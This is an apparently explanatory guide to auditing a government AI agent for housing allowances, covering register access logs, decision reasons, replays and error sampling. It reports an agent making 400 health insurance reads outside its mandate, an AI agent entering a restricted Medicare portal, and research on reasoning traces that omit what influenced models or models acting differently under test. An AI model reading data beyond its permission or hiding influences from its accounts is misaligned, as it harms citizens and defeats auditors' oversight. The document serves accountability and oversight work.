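The fund's main objection, which matters more to auditors, is to a change in who supplies the tracker's entries. The register that receives a query usually does this now, but under the draft the body that made the query would do it. Sepp and colleagues defend the change because that body knows the query's purpose and any reason to keep the query secret for now. The fund replied that the body might forget to show its entries. For a government-run agent, the change would leave citizens relying on the operator's own account of what the agent read, so an auditor would still need the register's log.

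The fund proposed that registers keep supplying the entries, but that every X-Road query for personal data include a required field for the reason. This seems the better design for auditors, because the operator would state the purpose and a separate body would record that the query took place.

### What misuse the tracker has revealed

Estonia's Justice and Digital Affairs Minister, Liisa Pakosta, has credited the tracker with helping to uncover several cases of misuse and a cyberattack. *Noomitus ja menetluse lõpetamise teade* (2024), from the country's data protection authority, Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, describes one episode in which a private individual made about 189,000 queries to the land register using people's identity codes, mainly over six days. People complained, and the authority issued a reprimand. Another reprimand (Andmekaitse Inspektsioon, 2024) concerned land register queries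 made over four days that June, which had left entries in people's trackers. Although the land register is open to the public, collecting personal data from it in bulk was not acceptable.

ERR News' *State systems illegally passing around personal data on massive scale* reported an older case that is closer to the problem with agents, in which the tracker exposed unlawful automatic queries by state systems. Many institutions' systems ran only a broad query. It looked to citizens as if doctors had opened their data, even when the citizens hadn't had an appointment for some time.

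Citizens therefore can't reliably tell from the tracker whether an agent or an official read their data. Under the draft law, an entry would include a name and identity code if a person made the query. An agent's read would presumably appear under its organisation's name alone, but so would a nightly data transfer. As the apparent doctors' visits showed, software can also leave entries that look as if a person made them. RmIT has proposed leaving out machine-to-machine queries that no official handles, to reduce clutter for citizens. If lawmakers adopted that rule without an exception for agents, the housing agent's reads could disappear from the tracker.

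A high query rate can sometimes show that software is making the queries. The 189,000 land register queries averaged about 22 a minute, day and night. But an agent that makes three queries about one applicant mid-morning looks much like a clerk. It is better to give the agent an account that nobody else uses and to include the run number and mandate number in every query.

Governments can make such records a condition of access. Estonia's enforcement register passes official queries about people's accounts to banks. The register did not store the contents of these queries, according to a bill published by the Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, so people couldn't see who had asked about them. The government then required the bodies that use the register to connect to the tracker by 1 October 2026. The tax board and bailiffs did so, but the police and the Internal Security Service missed the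 deadline. The ministry had their access suspended, according to Daily Baltic's *Estonia suspends police agencies’ access to enforcement register* (2026). A register owner could likewise deny access to an agent whose operator doesn't provide usable logs.

### Reconciling 60,000 reads with 60,420

The housing agent's log shows 60,000 register reads for the quarter's 20,000 applications, or three per application. The access logs from all the registers the agent's account could open show 60,420 reads by that account.

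She matches the entries in the agent log and the registers one by one, because the difference between the two totals can understate how many don't match. If the agent log contained 50 reads that the registers lacked, and the registers contained 470 that the agent log lacked, the totals would differ by only 420, although 520 reads were unmatched. Where a register stores the run number, she matches by that. Otherwise she matches by person, register and time, allowing a few seconds for differences between clocks. She then looks for unmatched entries in both the log and the registers.

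| Register | Reads in the agent log | Reads in the register's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Payroll | 20,000 | 20,000 | 0 |
| Tenancy | 20,000 | 20,020 | 20 |
| Health insurance | 0 | 400 | 400 |
| Total | 60,000 | 60,420 | 420 |

Every entry in the agent log has a match, so there is no sign that the software logged a read that never happened. The auditor next compares all 60,420 reads with the national login service's mandate log to check that a valid mandate covered each read when it took place. Mandates cover 60,020 reads, but none covers the 400 reads of the health insurance register.

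| Finding | What it supports | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| 60,000 reads match and have valid mandates | The agent made these reads with permission | Whether it needed the data and understood it |
| 400 health insurance reads have no mandate and no entry in the agent log | The agent's account read data outside the mandate | Why it did so, whether the data reached the model, and whether it affected any outcome |
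| 20 extra tenancy requests have mandates but no entry in the agent log | The agent log is incomplete, but these requests did not breach the mandate | Whether the register sent data in reply, and what else the log may have lost |

Before attributing the 400 reads to the agent, the auditor has to rule out that staff made them through a shared account. If only the agent's software held the credentials, and each read happened during a run for the person whose record was read, the agent almost certainly made them. The reads would then contradict the claim that every read that quarter had a valid mandate. Reads made at night in order of identity number would look more like a bulk job by someone else, and the auditor could not then decide whether the claim was true.

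The reason for the reads is harder to find. An insurance register may hold employment information, as Estonia's does, so the model could have read it to fill a gap in someone's payroll record. Or a developer could have left a test function switched on. The auditor should check whether the reads started after a particular update, and whether the people whose data was read had anything in common. She should also count those people, because 400 reads could involve 400 applicants or far fewer.

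Although the application form has no field for health insurance, the model might still have used someone's insurance status, for example to decide which months counted as employment. A higher refusal rate among people whose insurance data was read would be a reason to investigate, although the agent may have looked them up because their cases were already difficult. Replaying their runs without the insurance data would give better evidence. If the operator no longer has the software versions or the replies needed for a replay, the auditor should report the unauthorised reads and state that their effect is unknown.

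Ms Lind's first tenancy request, which timed out, is one of the 20 missing from the agent log. The software stopped waiting for a reply, but the register may still have sent her record. Twenty requests are only 0.03% of the total, but if the software never logs requests that time out, it could leave thousands out of the log when a register is slow.

Even if the 400 unauthorised reads had never happened, the auditor would need more than the registers' logs to prove that the agent stayed within its mandates. The auditor would also have to show that the agent could not have got the data elsewhere, such as from a local copy of a register.

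### How late an authority can learn of access

A breach in Australia shows why this comparison shouldn't wait for an annual audit. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a restricted statistics portal for Medicare, the public health insurance scheme. It accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). OpenAI told Services Australia, the agency responsible, 84 days later, on 10 September (EconoTimes, 2026, *OpenAI Notified Services Australia Months After Medicare Portal Access*). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached individual patient records. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said the company had taken "way too long" to report the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*).

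This case involved a research model rather than a citizen's agent, so it is not evidence of how often citizens' agents exceed their mandates. It does show that an authority may wait months for an operator to report an access. A register that deleted its logs after 60 days would have lost the relevant entries by then. If the housing authority compared the agent's log with the registers' logs every month, it could find reads like the 400 within weeks, while the evidence still existed.

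### Whether the agent needed the data, and whether it was current

An agent with a valid mandate can still read data it doesn't need. In November 2026, Estonia's data protection authority warned the police about their requests for medical information. An officer checking a gun licence had obtained an ambulance crew's notes, and the force's own review had missed it. Teige (2026) reported in *Watchdog Warns Police Over Patient Records* that officers must establish what they need, which law allows them to ask for it and whether a narrower question would be enough.

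The same test works for each of the agent's reads if the auditor applies it to fields as well as registers. The allowance may depend on Ms Lind's rent and who lives at her address. If the agent retrieved her whole tenancy contract, including the landlord's bank details, it read more than it needed. The operator may answer that the register offers only one query, which returns everything. In that case the register owner needs to provide a narrower one.

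By contrast, the agent read too little payroll data. It requested monthly totals, which reveal less about Ms Lind than a list of payments but couldn't show which money was back pay. Data protection law requires data to be adequate for its purpose as well as limited to it, and here the agent needed more detail.

The auditor should also check the recorded purpose, because software can automatically attach a purpose such as "housing allowance" to every query. She can compare each field retrieved with the form and with the questions the agent asked. If the agent regularly retrieves a field that never contributes to either, she should ask the operator why.

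To check whether data was current, the auditor needs to know when the register last updated the record and when the agent read it. Ms Lind's agent read her August pay on 14 September. If her employer had corrected it on 16 September and the authority had decided her case on 20 September, the authority would have used an outdated figure even though the agent had read the register correctly. Local copies of registers add another delay, which the auditor can measure by comparing a few records with the originals.

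### How a lawful read produced the wrong income

Ms Lind had allowed the agent to read her payroll data, her application required it, and the register's figures were correct and current. The mistake arose because "income" meant different things in different places.

| Source | Meaning of "income" | Ms Lind's August figure (euros) |
|---|---|---|
| Payroll register's monthly total | Everything the employer paid in that month | 1,850 |
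| Tool description given to the model | "Monthly income", with no further explanation | 1,850 |
| Housing allowance rule | Pay excluding one-off back pay | 1,250 |

The tool description didn't distinguish the register's total from the income that counts for the allowance, so the agent treated them as the same. The registers' logs can't reveal this kind of mistake, because they show only a permitted read that returned the right data. The reconciliation found nothing wrong with any of the 20,000 payroll reads.

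An auditor can look for misread fields by taking every figure on the form back to its source and comparing the definitions along the way. She can then run a fictitious applicant through the service with a known amount of back pay. The result helps her locate the fault:

- If the register doesn't mark back pay separately, the agent has to ask the citizen about unusual months.
- If the register marks it but the agent requests only totals, as in Ms Lind's case, the operator has to change the request.
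- If the agent receives the separate amounts and still adds them together, the fault lies in the model or its instructions.

Register owners' descriptions of their data may be out of date, so the auditor should compare the written definition with several actual replies. Sepp and colleagues explain that under Estonia's existing system, public bodies often fail to register changes in what their databases hold. A draft law would require these bodies to publish machine-readable descriptions of their data and keep them current. Finding out how many other applicants the misreading affected requires a separate estimate across all the applications.

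### Where the data went next

A register's log records nothing after the register replies, but the data may then be copied elsewhere. The model receives the whole run so far at each step, so it was sent Ms Lind's payroll figures when it requested her tenancy record, when it submitted the application and when it wrote its closing message. If an outside company hosts the model, that company received those figures at least three times.

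The auditor should list the places that could hold a copy of the personal data, including the model supplier's systems, the agent's memory of earlier conversations, any other agents involved, the logs, the tools that support staff use and the authority's case file. For each one, she needs to know who can read the data, how long it stays there and whether anyone uses it for another purpose, such as training a model. Contracts and settings show only what should happen, so she can also run a test by giving a fictitious applicant a distinctive income, such as 1,237.41 euros, and later searching for that number in every system she can access. If it turns up somewhere unexpected, data has leaked there. Failing to find it is weaker evidence that nothing leaked, because a system might store the number in another form or delete it before she looks.

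The 400 health insurance reads should be handled the same way, because correcting the agent's permissions would not remove data it had already copied. The operator should delete those copies, but only after the auditor has secured a protected copy, which is needed to tell the people affected what the agent had read about them.

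## Checking the reasons recorded for an outcome

Ms Lind's notice gives income above the limit as the only reason for the refusal. The auditor already knows that the income figure wrongly includes back pay, but still has to find out whether the reason justifies the refusal and whether it describes what led to it. These questions need different evidence, and a reason can justify a refusal without describing what led to it, or the reverse.

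### Four things called "the reason"

Asking the authority and the operator for "the reason" could produce any of four things. The *legal ground* is the rule the authority relies on and the facts that bring the case under it. The *rule path* is the series of conditions a program checked, with the values it used. The *reasoning trace* is the working text the model produced during the run. A *later explanation* is anything a person or a model writes after the outcome, such as a chatbot's reply when Ms Lind asks why the authority refused her.

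| | In Ms Lind's case | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal ground | The limit is 1,400 euros and her income averages 1,450 | That the refusal is lawful, if the facts are right | Whether the facts are right, and what caused the outcome |
| Rule path | The authority's software compared 1,450 with 1,400 and returned "refuse" | What the software did with the figure | Where the figure came from |
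| Reasoning trace | "The three months add up to 4,350, so average income is 1,450" | That the model produced this text during the run | Whether anything else influenced the figure |
| Later explanation | "Your income rose in August and took you over the limit" | What somebody told her | Whether it matches the run or the rule |

All four give income above the limit as the reason for the refusal. Their agreement is very weak evidence that this reason is correct, because each relies on the same figure of 1,450 euros.

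The auditor should also ask how the authority writes its notices. If its software fills in a template from the rule path, the notice will at least match the comparison the software made. If a language model writes the notice from the policy and the result, the text is an explanation written after the decision was made, even though the two arrive together.

### Checking the reason against the data and the law

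The first test needs no access to the model:

1. Find the version of the rule that applied on the day of the decision, and read how it defines each term.
2. Trace every fact in the notice to its source.
3. Redo the calculation using the legal definitions.
4. Check whether the result supports the outcome.
5. Look for other grounds that also applied.

Ms Lind's notice fails at the third step, because her income averages only 1,250 euros without the back pay.

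Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla (2025), in *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Legal Accountability in Public-Sector AI*, automated part of this check for CalFresh, California's version of SNAP. A language model translated the state's eligibility rules into logical statements. The researchers took 50 disputed cases from published appeal decisions and extracted the county's explanation, the outcome and the facts the claimant presented. A solver, software that evaluates logical conditions exactly, then tested whether the explanation was consistent with the rules. If it wasn't, the solver identified the conflicting clauses.

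A failed check means that the explanation doesn't justify the outcome. The outcome may still be right, because the county might have had a good ground and cited a bad one. A check can also pass when the explanation is faulty. Given only Ms Lind's notice, a solver would detect no conflict, because 1,450 does exceed 1,400. It would detect the conflict only if someone also entered the fact that the 600 euros was one-off back pay.

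The fifth step is easy to skip when the stated reason turns out to be true. *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (Arunkumar V, 2026) describes a family applying for public housing in the United States. The family has assets above the limit and owns a suitable home, and either fact alone bars it under the rules. A language model's explanation of the refusal cited only the assets. That reason was correct, and so was the regulation cited, but the family could bring its assets under the limit and still be refused again because it owns the home.

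Arunkumar V collected 141,750 explanations from 20 models across seven sets of coded rules. In the coded SNAP rules, 2,176 of the 3,108 combinations of facts that lead to a denial have at least two independent reasons. These are possible combinations, not counts of real households. The study looked at 17,859 explanations that gave at least one complete and correct reason for a denial with several. In 37% of them, no change to the facts cited would have altered the outcome. The strongest models' explanations cited facts that could change the result in 92% to 99% of these denials.

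When language models judged whether the stated reasons were correct, they accepted nearly all the explanations, including those that left out a decisive reason. An auditor who uses a model to read notices should therefore also check the case against every eligibility rule.

### What experiments show about reasoning traces

A reasoning trace may not accurately record how a model reached its answer, even though it reads much like a caseworker's notes. Researchers test this by giving the model a cue that changes its answer and then checking whether the trace mentions the cue.

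In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), Turpin and colleagues gave language models questions that suggested an answer, or gave them worked examples in which the right option was always in the same position. The models often followed these cues, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36% on a set of 13 reasoning tasks. Their explanations generally justified the answer without mentioning the cues.

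In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues repeated the exercise with models trained to reason at length. They added six kinds of hint to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it.

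Later results look better at first sight. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, used the same six kinds of hint on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download. A hint changed the answer in 10,276 cases. The share of traces that acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models and averaged 69.7%.

Some of this improvement probably comes from differences in test method. DeepSeek-R1, which scored 39% in 2025, scored 74.8% in Young's test. Young suggests that the new hints were more explicit, that the standard for counting a hint as acknowledged was broader, and that the company serving the model may have updated it. Scoring the same 10,276 cases a second way raised the average from 69.7% to 82.6%.

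These hints were in the question, whereas Ms Lind's payroll figures reached the model through a tool. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested whether this makes a difference. They gave 15 open-weight models a clue about the user's outlook, such as their political leaning, in either the user's message or a tool's reply, with identical wording. Among the answers that followed the clue, they counted how many traces recorded a decision to tailor the answer to it.

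On all 15 models, traces recorded this decision less often when the clue came from a tool than when it came from a user's message, by 8 to 77 percentage points. The researchers then instructed the models to name each source and explain how it had shaped the answer. This narrowed the difference in unrecorded influence between tools and users' messages on seven models and widened it on four. On four of the seven, the difference narrowed mainly because the traces left out more of the influence from users' messages than before.

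The finding matters for auditors because nearly everything a citizen's agent learns about a person comes from a tool. If a register returned an irrelevant detail that affected the agent's behaviour, the agent might well leave it out of the trace. However, the experiment used opinions rather than payroll figures, and an agent has good reason to mention an income it is calculating.

The closing message to the citizen is usually less informative than the trace. Using a rough keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, examined final answers from eleven leading models. They added a user's suggested answer to each of 1,708 questions and told the models to end with a line naming any information they had relied on. They then asked each question four more times without the suggestion.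 They counted the suggestion as influential if a model had given the suggested answer when it was included but gave it at most once in the four repeats.

Claude Opus 5.5 credited the suggestion in 10% of the cases where it made a difference, and GPT-6.1-sol did so in 17%. GPT-5.5 reached 55%, but also credited 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference. Special training helped some smaller models considerably, although one of them still got about one statement in six wrong. For high-stakes settings, Zhou and colleagues advise using such statements only in addition to rerunning the model without the information.

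Any trace may also leave out some of the model's reasoning. In *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026), many models became more accurate when the researchers added filler text. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 45.8% to 57.0% on one task. The filler contained no reasoning, so the model must have done the extra work without writing it down. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports that nine smaller open-weight models often kept writing as if they were still working out an answer after they had settled on one.

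Traces are more dependable when a model needs the written steps to get the answer, according to work summarised in *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026). A long benefit calculation might require such steps, but averaging three monthly totals probably doesn't, since a current model can do it without writing them out.

Traces have become more reliable since 2025, but they still only give an auditor leads to test. If Ms Lind's trace contains the words "August includes back pay, but I will use the total", the auditor has a strong lead. If the trace doesn't mention back pay, the model may still have taken it into account. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) points out that even a faithful trace can be wrong. The model may have done exactly what the trace records, "Add the three totals and divide by three", and still have been wrong to include the back pay.

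### Replaying the case unchanged

The next test is to run Ms Lind's application again 50 times. The auditor needs the software versions in use on 14 September and the register data as it stood that day. The agent must submit its forms to a test copy of the authority's system so that the runs don't create real applications in Ms Lind's name.

The agent may request something it didn't request in the original run, such as a list of individual payments, so the test registers have to be able to answer new requests, which a recording of the original tool replies can't do. If the agent asks Ms Lind a question, it should get the same scripted answer in every run.

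Suppose the auditor replays the case 50 times and gets these results:

| Income filed (euros) | Runs | What the agent did |
|---|---|---|
| 1,450 | 39 | Averaged the monthly totals |
| 1,250 | 7 | Requested individual payments and left out the back pay |
| 1,250 | 4 | Asked about August, then left out the back pay |

The authority's rule leads to a refusal in 39 of the 50 runs and an acceptance in the other 11. The agent therefore makes the mistake in most runs but sometimes avoids it with the same data and instructions. The observed refusal rate is 78%, but with only 50 runs, the true rate for this application could plausibly be from about 65% to 87%.

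This is itself a finding. Chance variation in the agent could lead to different decisions for two people with identical circumstances, and the authority could not point to any fact that justified the difference. One replay is also too few, because an operator that ran only one would have about a one-in-five chance of seeing the correct figure and might then report that it couldn't reproduce the problem.

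The 78% comes from repeated runs of one application, so it can't be used to estimate how many of the 20,000 applications contain a wrong income, since most people may have no back pay. To explain why the original run went wrong, the auditor can use the log, which shows that the agent requested monthly totals. The replays show only that the agent usually does so in this situation.

### Replaying it with one fact altered

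To find out what influences the result, the auditor changes one thing and repeats the 50 runs. She should decide in advance which changes to make and how large a difference she will count as an effect. The results below are again invented.

| Change | Correct income (euros) | Runs with the correct income |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,250 | 11 of 50 |
| August has no extra payment | 1,250 | 50 of 50 |
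| The extra 600 euros is overtime | 1,450 | 50 of 50 |
| The tool description explains that totals include back pay | 1,250 | 47 of 50 |
| Ms Lind has a different nationality | 1,250 | 12 of 50 |

The second row confirms that the back pay made the difference between acceptance and refusal. The overtime row checks that the agent doesn't simply leave out any unusual payment. The fourth change, adding one sentence to the tool description, is the most useful to the operator. It raises the number of correct runs from 11 to 47, far more than chance would explain. This is good evidence that the description's wording matters, even if no trace mentions the description.

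Changing the applicant's nationality makes almost no difference here, but a test of this size could easily miss an effect of ten percentage points. The auditor therefore shouldn't report that nationality has no influence. She would need more runs and more applicants to support that claim.

Altering one fact can also give a false negative when several grounds apply. If Ms Lind's tenancy also disqualified her, removing the back pay would leave the refusal in place, and her income would seem irrelevant. The auditor should first list every ground that applied and then alter the facts behind them in combination.

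The altered case must also make sense as a whole. If the auditor removes 600 euros from the payroll total but leaves it in the list of payments, she is testing how the agent handles contradictory records.

### Comparing similar cases

An auditor who cannot run the agent can still check a recorded reason against cases the agent has already handled. If the recorded reason is the real one, it should help her predict what happened to similar applicants.

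Mayne, Kang and colleagues tested explanations in this way in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026). They gave 18 models short descriptions of people or situations from seven datasets, on subjects such as heart disease, income and moral dilemmas. Each model answered a yes-or-no question and explained its answer. Other models then predicted that model's answer in a similar case, usually differing in no more than two features. They made one prediction without seeing the explanation and another after reading it.

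The explanations removed a net 11% to 37% of the prediction errors. They also worked better than explanations a different model wrote for the same answer, even when that model was stronger. This is good evidence that models' accounts of themselves contain information. But between 5% and 15% of the explanations led all five predicting models to the wrong answer.

In one of these cases, GPT-5.2 had to choose between continuing straight, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It continued straight and said it was following a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the sexes, it swerved. Someone who read only the first explanation would have had no reason to suspect that sex mattered.

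For the housing allowance, the auditor could search for applicants whose payroll records match Ms Lind's. She might find a Mr Holm, who had the same monthly pay and back pay, and whom the authority accepted on an income of 1,250 euros. The authority applied its limit consistently to the figures it received, so the difference must have arisen before then. But Mr Holm may have told the agent about the back pay, so the auditor should read both conversations before concluding that the agent treated identical cases differently.

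She can also test the recorded reason against all of the quarter's applications. If "income above 1,400 euros" bars an applicant, nobody whose form listed a higher income should have received the allowance. If even a few did, either the notice left out an exception or the software was applying a different rule.

### When a replay is impossible or unreliable

A replay tests the software that the auditor has, which may not be the software that handled the case. Suppliers withdraw old models and sometimes update a model without changing its name. Such an update is one possible explanation for DeepSeek-R1's two very different scores. If the operator can offer only a newer version, a correct result shows that the newer version can get the case right, but not that the old version handled it correctly.

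Some suppliers also limit control over a model's randomness. According to *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026), Claude Opus 5 rejects the settings that testers normally use to control how a model selects its words. An auditor can still run the case 50 times, but she can't force the model to select the same words again.

Register data can change as well. If Ms Lind's employer has since separated the back pay from her August salary, a replay against the live register would give the agent information it didn't have in September. Models may also behave differently when a case appears to be a test, so the auditor should make test cases look like ordinary applications.

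The contract should secure access to the supplier's old models for as long as the operator keeps records of the runs. If a model is no longer available, the auditor can still check the recorded reason against the data and the law, recalculate the result under the authority's rule, and compare similar cases, but she should report the cause of the agent's choice as unknown.

### A wider administrative record

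All these tests become easier if the authority documents the system before anyone complains. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (Caputo, 2026) proposes making such advance documentation a legal duty for US government agencies. American courts have traditionally reviewed an agency's decision by reading its record and the reasons in it. Caputo argues that this no longer works when a model helps decide, because the model's "reasons", if they exist, lie in patterns of activity inside it that people cannot yet interpret. Asking the agency for a better written explanation would encourage it to give a plausible account of the output, whether or not that account was true.

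Caputo would add a "Model and System Dossier" to the record, with more detail for systems that affect people more. It has nine parts:

| Part of the dossier | What it could contain for the housing agent |
|---|---|
| System and its role | Whether the agent only prepares forms or in effect settles the result |
| Sources of data | The registers it reads and known gaps in them |
| Performance | Error rates, including those for people with back pay |
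| Stress tests | Attempts to make it fail, and what the operator did about the failures |
| Monitoring plan | The change in refusals or errors that triggers a review |
| Explanations available | Traces, citations and other outputs, with their known weaknesses |
| Change log | Every change to the model, data or instructions, and why it happened |
| Governance | Who can approve a change and who reviews performance |
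| Procurement | Audit rights, and anything the supplier keeps secret |

The second part of the proposal is a "material-model-change trigger". An update can change the rule applied in practice even when the written rule stays the same. Caputo would check whether the update changes the outcomes, the factors behind them, the groups affected or the system's basic design. If the change is significant, the agency would have to revise the dossier, notify the public and explain the expected effects. The new tool description in the replay example might count as significant, because it would turn many refusals into acceptances.

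Under the third part, "deference to audit", a court would presume that the technical side of an agency's decision was reasonable if the agency had completed the dossier, tested and monitored the system, and obtained independent verification. A claimant could still win by identifying a specific flaw that the audits missed.

This would give agencies a strong incentive to test their systems. But the dossier describes the system as a whole, not the single run that Ms Lind is complaining about. The dossier would have helped her only if the performance tests had included applicants with back pay. Otherwise, the court would start by presuming that the agent was reasonable, and she would have to find the flaw herself. The presumption seems safer if the claimant also has a right to the records of her own run.

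Caputo suggests checking written explanations by comparing every citation with the record and testing any claim about what drove a decision against the system's behaviour in similar cases. No government has yet tried the full proposal. Caputo says the dossier will only add paperwork if the cost of audits rises as fast as the complexity of the systems.

### Leaving the decision to coded rules

Another option is to reduce how much of the outcome depends on the model. The housing authority already uses code to compare income with the limit. It could also write the calculation of income as code, and have the agent only gather the facts:

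countable income = (total pay − one-off back pay) ÷ 3 = (4,350 − 600) ÷ 3 = 1,250 euros

Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla mention Rules as Code, a movement whose supporters want governments to write laws in a form that computers can run, from the first draft. Its main attraction for an auditor is that the rule path becomes a complete account of the calculation. *From Stochastic Answers to Verifiable Reasoning* (2026), which applies coded rules to company founders, points out that people can inspect and correct the code, and that the same rule gives the same output on every run. An auditor would therefore need to replay this part of the case only once.

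The code could also produce the notice. Arunkumar V recommends building explanations directly from the function that makes the decision. The notice could then list every ground that applied, rather than only the one a model selected.

Language models can help write the code. The system in *Confidently Wrong* (2026) uses a model to read legislation and draft rules, each with a citation to its source. A solver then applies the rules to the applicant's data. The software checks that each cited provision exists, but the model may still have misread it, so a lawyer should compare the code with the text. Robodebt's software followed its business rules consistently, even though the law did not permit the scheme.

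Coded rules would not have helped Ms Lind if the agent had entered zero for back pay without checking, because the code would have correctly calculated 1,450 euros from a false input. One solution is to require a source for every fact and to allow the entry "not checked", which would stop the calculation until someone had checked. Some legal conditions also need judgment, such as whether a home is suitable or an excuse is reasonable. Code can record an official's judgment, but the auditor still has to examine how the official reached it.

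### Whether officials' reasons are any more faithful

An operator might object that this testing holds agents to a standard that human officials have never met. Good evidence supports part of that objection. Caputo cites a 1977 review by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, who found that people often misreport what influenced their judgments. In one of their studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and tended to prefer the pair on the far right. None gave its position as the reason, and when the researchers asked, nearly all denied that position had influenced them.

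An examiner who refuses a disability claim may not know what persuaded her either. Caputo concludes that written records make officials accountable for what they say they did, which may differ from what they did. Under American law, an agency's stated reasons are supposed to be its real ones, but courts have few ways to check.

A lawyer might reply that a legal reason is meant to show that the law and the facts support the decision, so that the citizen or a court can test it, and that it doesn't have to describe a cause. Sunny and Sivan-Sevilla similarly treat benefit notices as legal justifications rather than descriptions of a model. If Ms Lind's countable income really had been 1,450 euros, the refusal would have been justified whatever had happened inside the model.

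This reply is right about most of what a notice has to do, for both officials and agents. It also means that authorities shouldn't put reasoning traces into notices as if they were legal reasons. But sometimes the actual cause of a decision matters legally. An authority may not refuse someone because of her ethnicity and then cite a different ground. The cause also matters to anyone trying to prevent similar mistakes, and when an agent made the decision, replays can help to find the cause.

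Suppose the agent asked only applicants with foreign-sounding names for extra documents, and the authority refused those who missed the deadline. Each refusal notice could correctly give missing documents as the legal ground. The auditor would still have to find out why the agent asked only those applicants for extra documents.

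## Estimating how often outcomes are wrong and reporting the findings

The auditor knows that the authority should have accepted Ms Lind's application, and replays suggest that the tool description contributed to the mistake. The auditor doesn't yet know how many other people lost an allowance, what other mistakes the agent makes, or how many people it discouraged from applying.

### What counts as an error

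An outcome is wrong when it differs from what the citizen would have received if everyone had applied the rules correctly to the true facts. The error is the service's if the agent or the authority helped cause the difference. An applicant who hides a second job may also get a wrong outcome, but the auditor should count that separately.

An agency may define error more narrowly. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) estimates that people already on benefits missed out on £3.7 billion in the last financial year, 1.2% of spending, because they hadn't reported their circumstances accurately. According to DWP's *Unfulfilled eligibility in the benefit system* (2026), the department used to count this money as underpayments. It stopped after a review, because in law people aren't eligible for the extra money until they supply the correct information. Under such a definition, Ms Lind's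 loss might not count as an official error. An auditor should count the agent's mistakes as the service's errors, even when the citizen's name is on the form.

| Error | Example | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong refusal or amount | The agent includes back pay in Ms Lind's income | Decided applications |
| Wrong award | The agent leaves out a second adult in the household | Decided applications |
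| Benefit never claimed | The agent tells an entitled tenant that she doesn't qualify | Runs without an application, matched with registers |
| Deadline missed | The agent waits for a register to come back online, and the closing date passes | Dates in the agent log and the authority's rules |
| Claim abandoned | The run stops halfway, and the citizen thinks the agent has applied | Unfinished runs |

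If a wrong figure didn't change the outcome, the auditor should record it as a fault but not count it as a wrong outcome.

### Finding errors that leave no decision behind

The last three kinds of error may never appear among the quarter's 20,000 applications. Financial auditors have a similar problem with missing invoices. IAASA's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 530* (2022), which covers audit sampling, tells them to obtain evidence that the population they sample from is complete. For the housing agent, the complete population is every run in which someone asked about housing costs.

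Agents can fail by doing nothing. In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) placed ten language models in four simulated public-service workplaces, such as a city's budgeting round and a hospital's staff planning. The files contained unresolved problems. Given open instructions such as "Do what you want", the agents read the records in 96.9% of runs but produced a document or chose a task in only 18.7%. When told to write a summary, they produced something in 86.0% of runs but read the main records in only half. Several of the models were small or older, and no citizens were involved, so these figures can't predict how often a housing agent would fail to apply.

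Suppose 26,000 people asked Ms Lind's agent about housing costs and 20,000 of them applied. The auditor could examine the other 6,000 as follows:

1. She removes 1,000 people who applied by another route, which leaves 5,000.
2. She checks the payroll and tenancy registers and finds that 1,200 of them seem to have been entitled. She has to exclude back pay herself, or she will repeat the agent's mistake.
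3. She selects 200 of the 1,200 at random, contacts them and works out their full entitlement. It turns out that 110 were entitled.
4. She applies that 55% to all 1,200, which gives about 660 people, with a plausible range of 580 to 740.
5. She reads the conversations of the 110 to see why they didn't apply.

Only some of the 660 are the agent's errors. The agent contributed to the loss if it told someone she didn't qualify or stopped without warning, but not if she understood that she qualified and decided not to apply.

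The third step matters because registers rarely contain everything that determines entitlement. The Netherlands Court of Audit's *income schemes for the elderly dissected* (2019) estimated that between 48% and 56% of households entitled to an income supplement for older people did not receive it, or 34,000 to 51,000 households. The SVB, the agency that pays the supplement, later ran a pilot that used a cryptographic method to compare its data with income data held by the benefits agency UWV, without either agency seeing the other's data. The SVB contacted 1,000 households and found relatively few that were eligible. Its *Pilot non take-up AIO* reports that a substantial part of the group did not qualify, mostly because of foreign pensions, business profits or too much capital.

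An audit should include people who never opened the agent only if the operator promises that it will suggest benefits unprompted, as Ukraine plans. The auditor could then use the method in *Unclaimed Support* (2026) to estimate how many people missed out. This method applies a model of British benefit rules to survey data to estimate what people are entitled to, then compares that with what they report receiving.

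### What a sample of 300 can show

The auditor randomly selects 300 of the 20,000 applications that did reach the authority and decides them again. She uses itemised payroll data and asks applicants about anything unclear. She finds 12 wrong outcomes, or 4%. At that rate, 800 of the 20,000 applicants would have wrong outcomes.

Another sample of 300 might have contained 8 errors or 17, so she also needs an interval. The *Wilson interval* suits this kind of count. With *p* as the error rate in the sample, *n* as the sample size and *z* = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are:

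(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 12 errors in 300, the interval is (0.0464 ± 0.0231) ÷ 1.0128, or about 2.3% to 6.9%. The true number of wrong outcomes could plausibly be from about 460 to 1,370. If she drew many such samples, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

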